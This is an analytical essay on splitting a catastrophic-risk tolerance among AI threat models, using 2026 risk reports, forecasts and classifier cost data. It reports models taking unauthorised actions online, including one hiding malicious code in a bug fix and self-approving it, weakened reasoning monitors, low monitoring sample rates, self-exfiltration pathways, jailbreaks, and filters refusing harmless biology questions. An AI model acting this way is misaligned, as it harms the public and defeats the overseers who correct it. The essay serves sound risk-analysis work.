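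The number of threat models doesn't affect the ratings either. The August report covers both kinds of weapon in one chapter. Counting them as one threat model would loosen every limit under equal shares, but it wouldn't change the verbal ratings. A company could therefore split one danger into eight, rate each one low, and not notice that the combined risk isn't low.

Anthropic has used the rating words inconsistently. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because the summary had rated alignment risk "low" and the body had rated it "very low". The February report rates automated research "very low" in its summary table and "low for the time being" in the chapter, which may be why rud.is describes the August rating as unchanged. Mowshowitz doubts that a strict definition of these levels exists and calls the conclusion "kind of vibey".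 In its history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) had described the reports as documents that "quantify risk".

One part of the August report, on novel weapons, does contain probabilities. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a 1% to 10% chance that a given well-resourced group makes a serious attempt, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then releases the weapon, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying the low figures gives 0.0005% per group per decade, and multiplying the high ones gives 0.2%. With about ten such groups, the total is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range Mowshowitz reports.

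The high end of the range is 0.2% a year, a fifth of a 1% tolerance, and the low end is 400 times smaller. The rating "low, with substantial uncertainty" covers both. Mowshowitz thinks even the high end is too low, because large states have often tried to build such weapons and have sometimes released pathogens by accident. The figures also estimate the total risk of catastrophe, but a developer is responsible only for the risk its models add, which depends on how much they help. In May 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold from models that "significantly help" such groups to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic concedes in its August report that its models may give significant help but concludes that they don't meet the new threshold.

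The February report gives one rule for combining threat models, in its footnotes on sabotage. Anthropic reasons that if sabotage by an AI raised the likelihood of another global catastrophe by 50%, the expected harm from the sabotage would be about half the expected harm from that other danger. If the other threat models carry a combined 0.6% yearly risk, and there is a 10% chance that a model commits sabotage of this kind, sabotage adds 0.6% × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.03 percentage points. Giving misalignment a fixed share of the risk tolerance does not account for the fact that halving the other risks would also halve this added risk, without any work by the alignment team.

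### Why the misalignment rating rose

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two sets of incidents. On 30 July, the company reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without cyber safeguards for testing, and reached the internet because someone had misconfigured an outside testing environment. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

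The institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, according to rud.is. In ten of those runs, models took 19 actions against real targets, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model tried to plant malicious code in open-source software. It hid the code inside a genuine bug fix and used a second account to approve its own change.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported the new rating on the day of publication. Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but raised the rating to reflect its uncertainty. A Claude model that the company had asked to review the draft wrote that senior staff had argued on both sides of the decision, according to The Next Web.

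Raising a rating because of doubt works like a safety margin, and the company was probably right to do it here, since it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the institute's test. But the higher rating did not reduce the risk allowed for the other threat models. Under a fixed tolerance, a developer that raised its estimate for misalignment from 0.1% to 0.3% would have to take the extra 0.2 percentage points from an unused share or a reserve, reduce another risk, or hold a model back.

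### Eight listed pathways and everything else

The August report breaks misalignment risk into a sum:

Total = listed pathways + unlisted pathways + engineered misalignment

Each term is the expected catastrophic harm that remains after safeguards. The listed pathways are eight ways in which a misaligned model could do lasting damage:

- doing poor work on safety research without admitting it
- undermining particular safety projects
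- planting flaws in code that a later misaligned model could use
- corrupting the training data of later models
- copying itself out of the company and running on its own
- running undetected inside the company
- undermining research at other large AI developers
- undermining decisions in major governments

Engineered misalignment is the kind that a person or an AI builds into a model on purpose.

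For the listed pathways, Anthropic separates three kinds of misalignment. It estimates the risk from each by multiplying the probability that the misalignment exists, the harm it would do, and the fraction of that harm the company would fail to prevent.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgement of the danger | Would the company prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Already seen, but expected harm is low | Likely |
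| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and present only in some situations | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

Most of these judgements rest on Anthropic's claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan or act against its oversight without leaving evidence. In its tests, models were bad at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising what they did. Anthropic concedes in the report that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Suppose a developer is 95% sure of such a claim, and puts the yearly risk at 0.01% if the claim is true and 2% if it is false. The overall risk is about 0.11%, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the case where the claim is false. More work on the individual pathways would barely reduce the overall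 risk.

The evidence for the claim has also weakened. Models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read it. Anthropic found that its training process had mistakenly shown this reasoning to the grader in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. A model graded on its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic believes the mistake substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview by reading its reasoning.

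Anthropic also expects to catch misaligned models because a model would probably have to try a harmful action many times to succeed once. The chance of catching one depends on how much of the models' activity Anthropic monitors. It checks 25% of the potentially consequential actions its coding agents take, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic that involves tools. If the monitors recognised every harmful action they checked, they would have a 94% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts by a coding agent, but only a 2% chance for ten attempts in the other traffic. According to rud.is, all the cyber incidents behind the new rating happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

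Anthropic argues that the unlisted pathways carry little risk, essentially because it searched hard for ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe and these eight cover what it found. It reserves none of its risk tolerance for them, whereas NASA's guidance would, for a new technology, reserve half or more. Mowshowitz rejects the argument, saying that such reasoning usually takes the clearest version of a danger, shows that it is unlikely, and concludes that the whole danger is unlikely. Safeguards against the eight listed dangers are evidence about other dangers only if their designers did not have the eight in mind, and Anthropic's designers did.

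A better defence of the unlisted term is that some safeguards do not depend on the list. The monitors check for deception of users, weakened security and attempts to avoid observation, as well as for signs of the eight pathways. If the models really lack covert capabilities, the monitors should also catch some dangers nobody has described. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic has a poor record of noticing problems. Models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and the company found out only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to search old records.

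The sabotage threat model has also narrowed. In February, it included harm from "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". The August version excludes honest mistakes, so Anthropic no longer rates that danger. An agent with access to a sensitive group of computers had deleted a large number of other people's computing jobs, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent made a mistake but cannot confirm this, because no monitor was recording. A developer with a fixed risk budget would have to give harmful mistakes a share under one threat model or another, so it would have less reason to argue about whether this was sabotage or a mistake.

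Anthropic rates the risk of engineered misalignment as low because someone would have to insert it undetected and few people would have a motive. Mowshowitz points out that the total risk from misalignment must then be at least low, since a sum can't be smaller than its largest part. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view that its arguments probably still support "very low". Mowshowitz would put the overall rating at medium.

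### Cyberattack has no rating

The four threat models don't include cyberattacks, which Campos and colleagues used to illustrate a risk budget. Mowshowitz finds the omission odd, even granting that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough. Yet rud.is considers cyber capability the biggest influence on the August report. It raised the misalignment rating and affected how long the company keeps customers' data.

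Anthropic's reply is in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), under which it publishes the reports. The policy covers only the catastrophic risks that the company prioritises most, and defines catastrophic risk by examples such as existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A cyberattack that cost $500 million would fall far short of these examples. Anthropic also acted on cyber risk without rating it, by keeping its most capable models from general release until it had stronger safeguards and giving selected organisations access so that they could secure critical software. OpenAI similarly slowed the release of a model in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

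The definition is reasonable, but it means a developer with a lower bar for catastrophe cannot get its total risk by adding up the ratings. If such a developer copied Anthropic's list and divided a 1% tolerance equally, each of the four threat models would get 0.25% and cyberattack would get nothing. A cyber risk of 0.3% a year could then push the total to 1.3% even if every team stayed within its limit.

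### Eleven months without the filters

In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with filters that block answers that might help someone build a biological weapon. From then until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging of what they would have flagged.

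When Anthropic found the gap, it had a Claude model search everything the contractors had typed. The model marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from testers deliberately trying to break the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the testers' conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

That is fairly reassuring about the 62 but less so about the testers, because staff read about 8% of the testers' conversations (378, by subtraction). Anthropic concedes that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and a testing role would have given that person an excuse to ask about pathogens. The company argues that the conversations were mostly short, while real help with a weapon takes weeks of repeated use. Mowshowitz is less sure, since an attacker might be stuck on one problem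 that a single answer could solve.

The February report rated this risk "very low but not negligible" while the gap was open, and "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". In August Anthropic corrected the February rating to low. It also now considered it more likely that other, similar gaps existed.

If the company had set a numerical share for this threat model, it might have exceeded that share for eleven months without knowing. A margin on the estimate would have helped, and so would testing each filter on every route to the model, for instance by sending a harmless question that should trigger it. A reserve would not have been the right remedy, because this danger was already on the list of threat models.

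### METR's review of the rating for automated research

In March and April 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February chapter on automated research. In that chapter, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was far from being able to automate research, and that the resulting risk of catastrophe was therefore very low. Most of the company's tests had become too easy to measure the model's abilities, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

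The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objects that this answer could mean any chance from 0% to 50%. Five people initially gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. The survey's title and opening line also told staff that the company would use the results to decide whether to rule out the capability.

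An answer of "below 50%" is very weak evidence that a risk fits within a small share of a risk budget. If the chance that a model can automate research is 49%, and the chance of catastrophe given that ability is 1%, the risk is about 0.49%, almost twice an equal share of 0.25%. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people give any percentage. It also argued that AI could speed up research dangerously before fully automating it, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

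METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any important field after months of use. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. The review was not fully independent, because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though the company removed nothing.

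The August report has a more concrete test, CoBench, which scores models on finding the causes of technical problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and Model 2, a more capable model that the company uses only internally, scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. The distance to 85% is more informative than "below 50%", but nobody has shown what probability of catastrophe corresponds to either score. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, gained the power in April to request an outside review of the risk reports, but did not use it for the August one.

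### From one company's risk to the industry's

Anthropic produces the risk reports under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Version 3 drops the company's earlier commitment to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Anthropic reasons that the danger to the public depends on all developers together. If a careful developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

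The policy now lists safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what its rivals do, and separately lists more demanding ones that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI considers it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company won't follow in practice. GovAI worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

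The old commitment resembled a risk tolerance, although Anthropic never put a probability on "acceptable". Under the new reasoning, the total that matters is the whole industry's. Somebody would have to divide it among developers before any developer could divide its share among threat models, and no developer can impose that first division on its rivals. If the industry's tolerance were 1% a year and there were five similar developers, equal shares would allow each developer 0.2% a year, or 0.05% for each of four threat models.

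Each risk report measures risk in two ways. One is marginal risk, the risk Anthropic's models add to that from other developers' models. Suppose rival models already give bioweapons attackers enough help to cause a 1% yearly risk, and an equally capable Claude model would raise it to 1.05%, a marginal risk of 0.05 percentage points. Every other developer could say the same of its own model, so all of them could report tiny risks while the public faced a risk of about 1%.

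The absolute measure is the risk the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. It doesn't fall when a competitor behaves badly, and a company can estimate it without knowing its competitors' secrets. METR agreed that in February this risk, too, was very low for automated research. A developer could set its own tolerance for the absolute measure and divide it among its threat models. Staying within that tolerance would not make the industry safe, since other developers might not do the same, and the developer might lose customers to them. The prospect of losing customers led Anthropic to give up its earlier promise.

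Anthropic thinks the best solution is for outside bodies to decide which developers must present an analysis of their risks and whether their arguments are good enough. A body with that authority could also set the industry's total tolerance for catastrophic risk and each developer's share of it.

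## What is known about the size and cost of AI threats

A regulator dividing an industry's risk tolerance would need much the same information as a developer dividing its own. Proportional shares require a baseline risk for every threat model, just as the ARINC method required a predicted failure rate for every subsystem. Equalizing marginal cost requires an estimate of what it costs to reduce each risk. Forecasters have published many estimates of AI risk, but most cover AI as a whole. Biological misuse has the best figures for both the size of the risk and the cost of reducing it.

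### Estimates of the total

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong records of prediction, asked a panel how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe. It defines a global catastrophe as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert estimate is 0.08% by 2030 if AI remains a capable assistant, and 1% if it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

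The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the experts' overall figures, 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, with forecasts from four leading AI models. In September 2026 the models' median forecast was 0.01% for the next twelve months, 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by 2050. The 2030 figure averages about 0.11% a year, more than ten times the forecast for the next twelve months, so a developer that set its shares from this year's baselines would soon have to redo them.

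The Institute's dashboard also forecasts harm from human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misalignment incidents separately, as proportional shares require. But a developer should be careful about using AI models' estimates as baselines. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question. The models mentioned polls, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks their answers probably echo published surveys.

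The dashboard's models may deserve more trust, since a model matched skilled human forecasters on the Institute's own benchmark in July 2026. But a benchmark can score only questions whose answers become known, so nobody can yet score a forecast of an AI catastrophe. The four models' estimates for 2050 also ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher estimates. They come from a Delphi study run in late 2025, in which experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revised their answers. The 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk over the following five years, and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody added new safeguards. "Dangerous capabilities" had the highest estimate at 21.5%, about 70 times the 0.3% from the Institute's panel.

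### Definitions and disagreement

Most of that gap comes from different definitions of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues defined it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The Institute set its threshold at the deaths of 10% of the population, or about 800 million people.

The Institute also asked its panel about an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, compared with 2% for the larger catastrophe. Experts gave one-in-four odds that the smaller event would happen by 2031. That means a probability of about 16% if the odds apply only to futures in which such an event happens by 2050, and 25% if they apply to all futures. The panel's estimate for 2031 was therefore higher under the broader definition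 by a factor of roughly 50 on the first reading and 80 on the second. The first factor covers most of the gap between the panel's estimate for the larger catastrophe and the highest single risk in the Delphi study, and the second covers all of it.

Some disagreement probably remains, because the Delphi experts gave high odds to many risks. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the odds this way, since they never asked for a joint probability and the catastrophes are likely to be correlated. If the 18 risks were largely different names for the same events, the total might be little more than 21.5%. The two groups' estimates for the smaller catastrophe could therefore be nearly the same or differ by a factor of about five.

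Part of the remaining difference may arise because Saeri and colleagues report averages while the Institute reports medians, and a few very high answers pull an average up. Among the AI researchers Kauk surveyed, the median was 5% and the average was 16.2%. The Delphi experts also rated only the risks in their own fields, and people who choose to work on a danger may be more worried about it than other people are.

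Estimates also depend on which deaths are attributed to AI. In an exercise by the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024), one member's figures imply about a 40% chance that AI causes a million deaths within ten years. That forecaster counted wars fought with AI, which a developer dividing up its own risk tolerance would probably leave out.

| Who made the estimate | What counts as a catastrophe | Period | Probability |
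|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | More than 10% of people die | By 2030 | 0.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI models | At least 10% of people die | By end of 2030 | 0.47% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion | By 2050 | 62% |
| Saeri and colleagues, weapons and cyberattacks only | A million deaths, $100 billion or comparable intangible harm | By late 2030 | 21% |
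| Kauk, AI researchers | Extinction or permanent loss of power | No date | 5% |

Whether meeting a tolerance of 1% a year requires any work depends on how catastrophe is defined. Spread evenly, a 2% chance by 2050 is about 0.08% a year, well below the tolerance, while a 62% chance is about 4% a year, four times the tolerance. Both forecasts cover all developers' systems combined and assume that companies and governments will keep adding safeguards. They are therefore closer to estimates of the risk that remains after safeguards than of the risk without them.

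The definition of catastrophe also changes how the threats rank, which is a bigger problem for proportional shares. For the smaller event, the Institute's forecasters most often expected it to be caused by AI errors in critical infrastructure or by cyberattacks, and ranked deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower. For extinction or permanent loss of power, Kauk's models chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers and malicious use in almost none. A developer that defined catastrophe as $100 billion of damage would give cyberattacks a large share of its tolerance, while one that counted only human extinction would give most of it to misalignment.

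### Biological misuse

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 skilled general forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

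The experts also considered a future in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They put the risk in that case at 1.25%, or 0.4% with safeguards. If the risk without AI's help is roughly 0.3%, AI adds 0.95 percentage points without safeguards and 0.1 with them, a nearly tenfold reduction.

A developer could not make that cut alone. The safeguards included protection against jailbreaks, a requirement that companies keep the weights of leading models private, and a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A developer can add jailbreak protections to its own models, but it cannot force rivals to keep their weights private, and governments would have to require the screening.

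The 0.3% estimate also went out of date almost immediately. Most of the experts thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. By the experts' reasoning, 1.5% was then the better estimate. A developer that had set its biological share from 0.3% would have used a baseline five times too small.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reached similar numbers by another method. Considering only individuals and very small groups, Righetti multiplied the number of people with enough training by the fraction who could make a virus, the chance they would avoid being stopped, the rate at which such people try, and the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic. With AI that coaches people through both the laboratory work and the planning, the estimated number able to carry out an attack rises from about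 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly risk rises less, from 0.15% to 1.0%, because Righetti assumes that people with less training are less likely to try.

Six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the work put the rise at 0.1% to 0.6%. Together the two studies suggest that AI without further safeguards would add between 0.5 and 1.2 percentage points a year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the Institute helped run Righetti's survey. Righetti's own 90% range for the risk with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%. Under a tolerance of 1%, a risk at the low end would require almost no work, while one at the high end would have to be cut at least thirteenfold.

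Righetti's report equates 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion, which makes a million deaths equivalent to about $8 trillion. At that rate, the Delphi study's two main measures of catastrophe, a million deaths and $100 billion, differ about eightyfold, so the study's 21% estimate is not the chance of a million deaths.

### Cyberattack and misalignment

The Delphi study puts cyberattacks in the same category as weapons, including biological ones, so a developer cannot use the 21% for that category (95% interval 15.1% to 27.5%) to divide its tolerance between cyberattacks and biological weapons.

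The Institute's panel forecast cybercrime losses, not catastrophes. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses in 2025, and the median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI improves slowly and $70 billion if it improves rapidly. The $24 billion difference is roughly what faster AI progress adds, but it consists mostly of fraud against large numbers of people, and many such losses could occur without any event covered by a developer's risk tolerance. Estimates that follow an attack step by step, such as those from the 2025 risk-modelling method for AI-assisted cyberattacks, are more useful for setting a threat model's share of the tolerance.

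The Delphi experts put the probability of a catastrophe from misalignment at about 17% over five years, falling to 9% if governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. Misalignment overlaps with the "dangerous capabilities" category, which covers harm from misaligned systems as well as from criminals, so adding the two probabilities would count some catastrophes twice. Anthropic rates the misalignment risk from its own activities as low. Both assessments could be right, since the experts were judging the whole field and using a looser definition of catastrophe, but one can't be converted into the other.

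The experts' estimates of what safeguards achieve are weak evidence of how hard each risk is to reduce. They estimated that pragmatic efforts would cut the risk from weapons and cyberattacks from 21% to 12%, the risk from dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 12%, and the risk from misalignment from 17% to 9%, a reduction of a little under half in each case. Saeri and colleagues left "pragmatic" undefined because a spending figure might have anchored the answers, so each expert may have imagined a different programme with a different budget.

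### The price of filtering dangerous answers

Developers can directly measure the drawbacks of a safeguard against misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., January 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained to recognise requests and answers about chemical, biological and similar weapons. The filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the share of ordinary conversations it refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

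A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the extra computing to about 1% and the refusals to 0.05% in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first replaced the separate checks on questions and answers with one filter that reads both together, which worked better but used more computing. They then put a filter that needs less computing in front of it, so that only about a tenth of the traffic needed the second check. Finally, they cut the first check's computing further by having it read signals the model had already computed while writing its answer.

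| System | Extra computing | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 23.7% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | About 36% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cheap filter first, then a stronger one | About 7% | 5 | 569,000 |
| The same, using the model's internal signals | About 1% | 1 | 198,000 |

The two middle costs follow from the ratios that Cunningham and colleagues report. The last system looks best on both measures, but its lower cost is much more certain than its extra strength, for which the evidence is weak. If it had been no stronger than the first system, testers making 198,000 attempts would have found about four serious jailbreaks on average, but they would have found one or none about 12% of the time.

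Under the equal marginal cost rule, a price can therefore go out of date within a year. A developer that accepted more biological risk in 2025 because filters were expensive would have had good reason to accept less in 2026. The rule also requires the cost of removing a given amount of risk, which the measurements don't give. Testers count jailbreaks per thousand attempts, while the epidemic study gives probabilities per year. Connecting the two would require an estimate of how many real attackers would keep trying for long enough. For the first system, the jailbreaks that worked on every test question took an average of 27 hours to find. A jailbreak can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two that Cunningham and colleagues tested lowered the model's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%.

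### What stronger models cost to protect

Safeguards became more disruptive to users again when the models became more capable. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that blocked almost every biology question and passed it to a less capable model. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, reported an early Anthropic figure that the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In a small test published under the name seconds0, the filters blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions. They blocked all 15 on high-school biology and none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics.

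Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August a retrained filter cut these interventions in biology by about 85%. The model still did not answer questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional researchers could not use it for much of their work. The figure of 1% extra computing does not include their loss of access to the better model. Anthropic thought that holding the whole model back for weeks or months would be worse.

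Cyber safeguards also interrupt harmless work, but the published figures are less complete. On 12 June the US government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's cyber filters. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users, and restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new filter blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases and interrupts harmless coding work more often, but does not say how often. Kelly, on the software vendor Waxell's blog, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the next version, Fable 5.1, would interrupt coding sessions about 60% less often, but the resulting rate can't be calculated without the starting rate.

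Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* explains that security professionals who pass the company's verification get filters that block less. A customer who analyses malware for a living can then keep working, while the filters stay strict for everyone else. How much a cyber safeguard disrupts legitimate work therefore depends partly on how well a company knows its customers.

The costs of guarding against misalignment are monitoring, research and slower releases. These safeguards have no natural counterpart to the refusal rate, since they aren't meant to stop the person using the model. At the sampling rates in Anthropic's August report, checking most internal traffic as often as the consequential actions of coding agents are checked would take 125 times as many checks of that traffic. A developer could price the extra checks from its own accounts, but it would still have to guess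 how much catastrophic risk they removed.

### Moving people between threats

A developer short of specialists also needs to know whether staff can switch from working on one threat to another. In the month before Fable 5's release, Anthropic transferred people from various teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards. It did not give the headcount or explain what work the other teams put off.

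The transfer suggests that engineers can move quickly from work on one kind of misuse to another. The biological and cyber filters both use a smaller AI system trained to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. But people with specialist knowledge still have to decide where the boundary lies. When Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology filter, it consulted experts inside and outside the company, and a security engineer could not have replaced them. It is harder to say whether someone who builds filters could soon do useful research on misalignment, and one transfer between teams is not enough evidence.

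When engineers can move quickly between teams, it is easier to bring the marginal cost of reducing risk closer to equal across threat models, because a manager can assign each engineer where the next month of work removes the most risk. When they cannot move, each team has a fixed budget of labor and may be unable to meet its share of the risk tolerance in time, even if doing so would cost little money.

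### Which rules today's data can support

Dividing a tolerance equally requires only a count of threat models, but the count varies. Anthropic rates four threat models, while the Delphi study covers 24 kinds of risk, many of which a developer would not consider catastrophic. Dividing a 1% tolerance equally would give each of the 24 about 0.04%, compared with 0.25% for each of four.

A developer can calculate proportional shares, but the result depends on which survey it uses. The Delphi figures would split a 1% tolerance into 0.55% for weapons and cyberattacks together and 0.45% for misalignment, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. If the developer treated Kauk's 88% as a weight, misalignment would get 0.88%. The risk-management standard ISO 31000, as Saeri and colleagues describe it, recommends dividing effort in proportion to expected harm. That would avoid giving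 the most dangerous threat the loosest limit, but it requires the same unreliable baselines.

The equal marginal cost rule has the least data behind it. For biological misuse, a developer has a before-and-after estimate of risk and a measured cost for one of the safeguards. These give at best an average cost for a large reduction in risk, but the rule requires the cost of the next small reduction. For cyberattack and misalignment, a developer would have to supply the missing risk estimates itself. Its one advantage over a regulator is that it already has records of the computing and staff time each safeguard uses.

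Nobody can measure how much to keep in reserve, but the epidemic study gives some idea of how wrong a careful estimate can be. Experts in the relevant field misjudged the arrival of one AI ability by at least five years, and correcting that mistake raised their estimate of the risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. This fivefold increase matches NASA's suggested ratio of total to known risk for new technology under heavy time pressure. However, one example cannot confirm NASA's ratio, and this one concerned a danger that was already known.

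## One developer, four rules: a worked example

This example uses an imaginary developer with invented figures, because no AI developer has published both a baseline risk and a cost of reduction for each of its threat models. None of the figures is an estimate of real AI risk. The developer accepts a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe and has identified three threat models, whose baseline risks add up to 6%.

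| Threat model | Baseline risk per year | Difficulty (staff-years) |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 2% | 10 |
| Cyber misuse | 1% | 30 |
| Misalignment | 3% | 60 |

Difficulty here means the number of staff-years it takes to cut a risk by a factor of e (about 2.7). The first 10 staff-years on biological misuse reduce that risk from 2% to 0.74%, and the next 10 reduce it to 0.27%. A tenfold cut takes 2.3 times the difficulty, which is 23 staff-years for biological misuse, 69 for cyber misuse and 138 for misalignment.

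If a threat model has baseline risk b, difficulty c and share s of the tolerance, reducing its risk to s takes c × ln(b/s) staff-years. The developer wants to minimize the total staff-years across its three threat models, with shares that add up to 1%.

### The cheapest shares

Tightening a threat model's share s by a tiny amount x takes about c × x/s more staff-years, where c is its difficulty. The equal-marginal-cost rule requires this extra work to be the same for all three threat models. That makes c/s the same for all three, so the shares that take the least total work are proportional to difficulty. The difficulties add up to 100, so the shares are 0.1% for biological misuse, 0.3% for cyber misuse and 0.6% for misalignment.

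At these shares, removing another hundredth of a percentage point of risk would take about one staff-year for any of the threats. With equal shares, it would take about 0.3 staff-years for biological misuse and 1.8 for misalignment, which is six times as much work for the same reduction in risk.

The baselines don't affect which shares minimize total staff-years. The work required, c × ln(b/s), equals c × ln(b) − c × ln(s), and the developer's choice of s changes only the second term. If the misalignment baseline were 30% instead of 3%, the developer would need 138 more staff-years, but shares of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.6% would still minimize the total.

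The developer still needs the baselines to know how much work to do. Under the shares that require the least work, it plans 97 staff-years on misalignment, enough to cut that risk fivefold. If the baseline is really 30%, that work leaves a misalignment risk of 6%, six times the developer's whole tolerance.

Dutch engineers used the same cost curve in the 1950s. David van Dantzig, a mathematician on the first Delta Committee, assumed that every extra metre of dike height cost the same and that each extra 33 cm cut the chance of a flood by a factor of e. TU Delft's *Economic Optimization Example* gives the committee's figures for South Holland. With those figures, the flood probability with the lowest total cost is about 8 in a million per year. The height of the existing dike sets the baseline but doesn't change this result.

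### What the other rules cost

The table compares the shares that need the fewest staff-years with equal shares, proportional shares and shares set by expected benefit. The split by expected benefit is for a company that earns most of its money from coding and so gives cyber misuse 0.6%. The last column shows the total risk that would remain if the developer had only 163 staff-years and raised all the shares in proportion until the work fitted.

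| Rule | Biological misuse | Cyber misuse | Misalignment | Staff-years to reach 1% | Risk left with 163 staff-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal marginal cost | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 163 | 1.00% |
| Proportional shares | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.5% | 179 | 1.18% |
| Equal shares | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.33% | 183 | 1.22% |
| Shares by expected benefit | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 201 | 1.47% |

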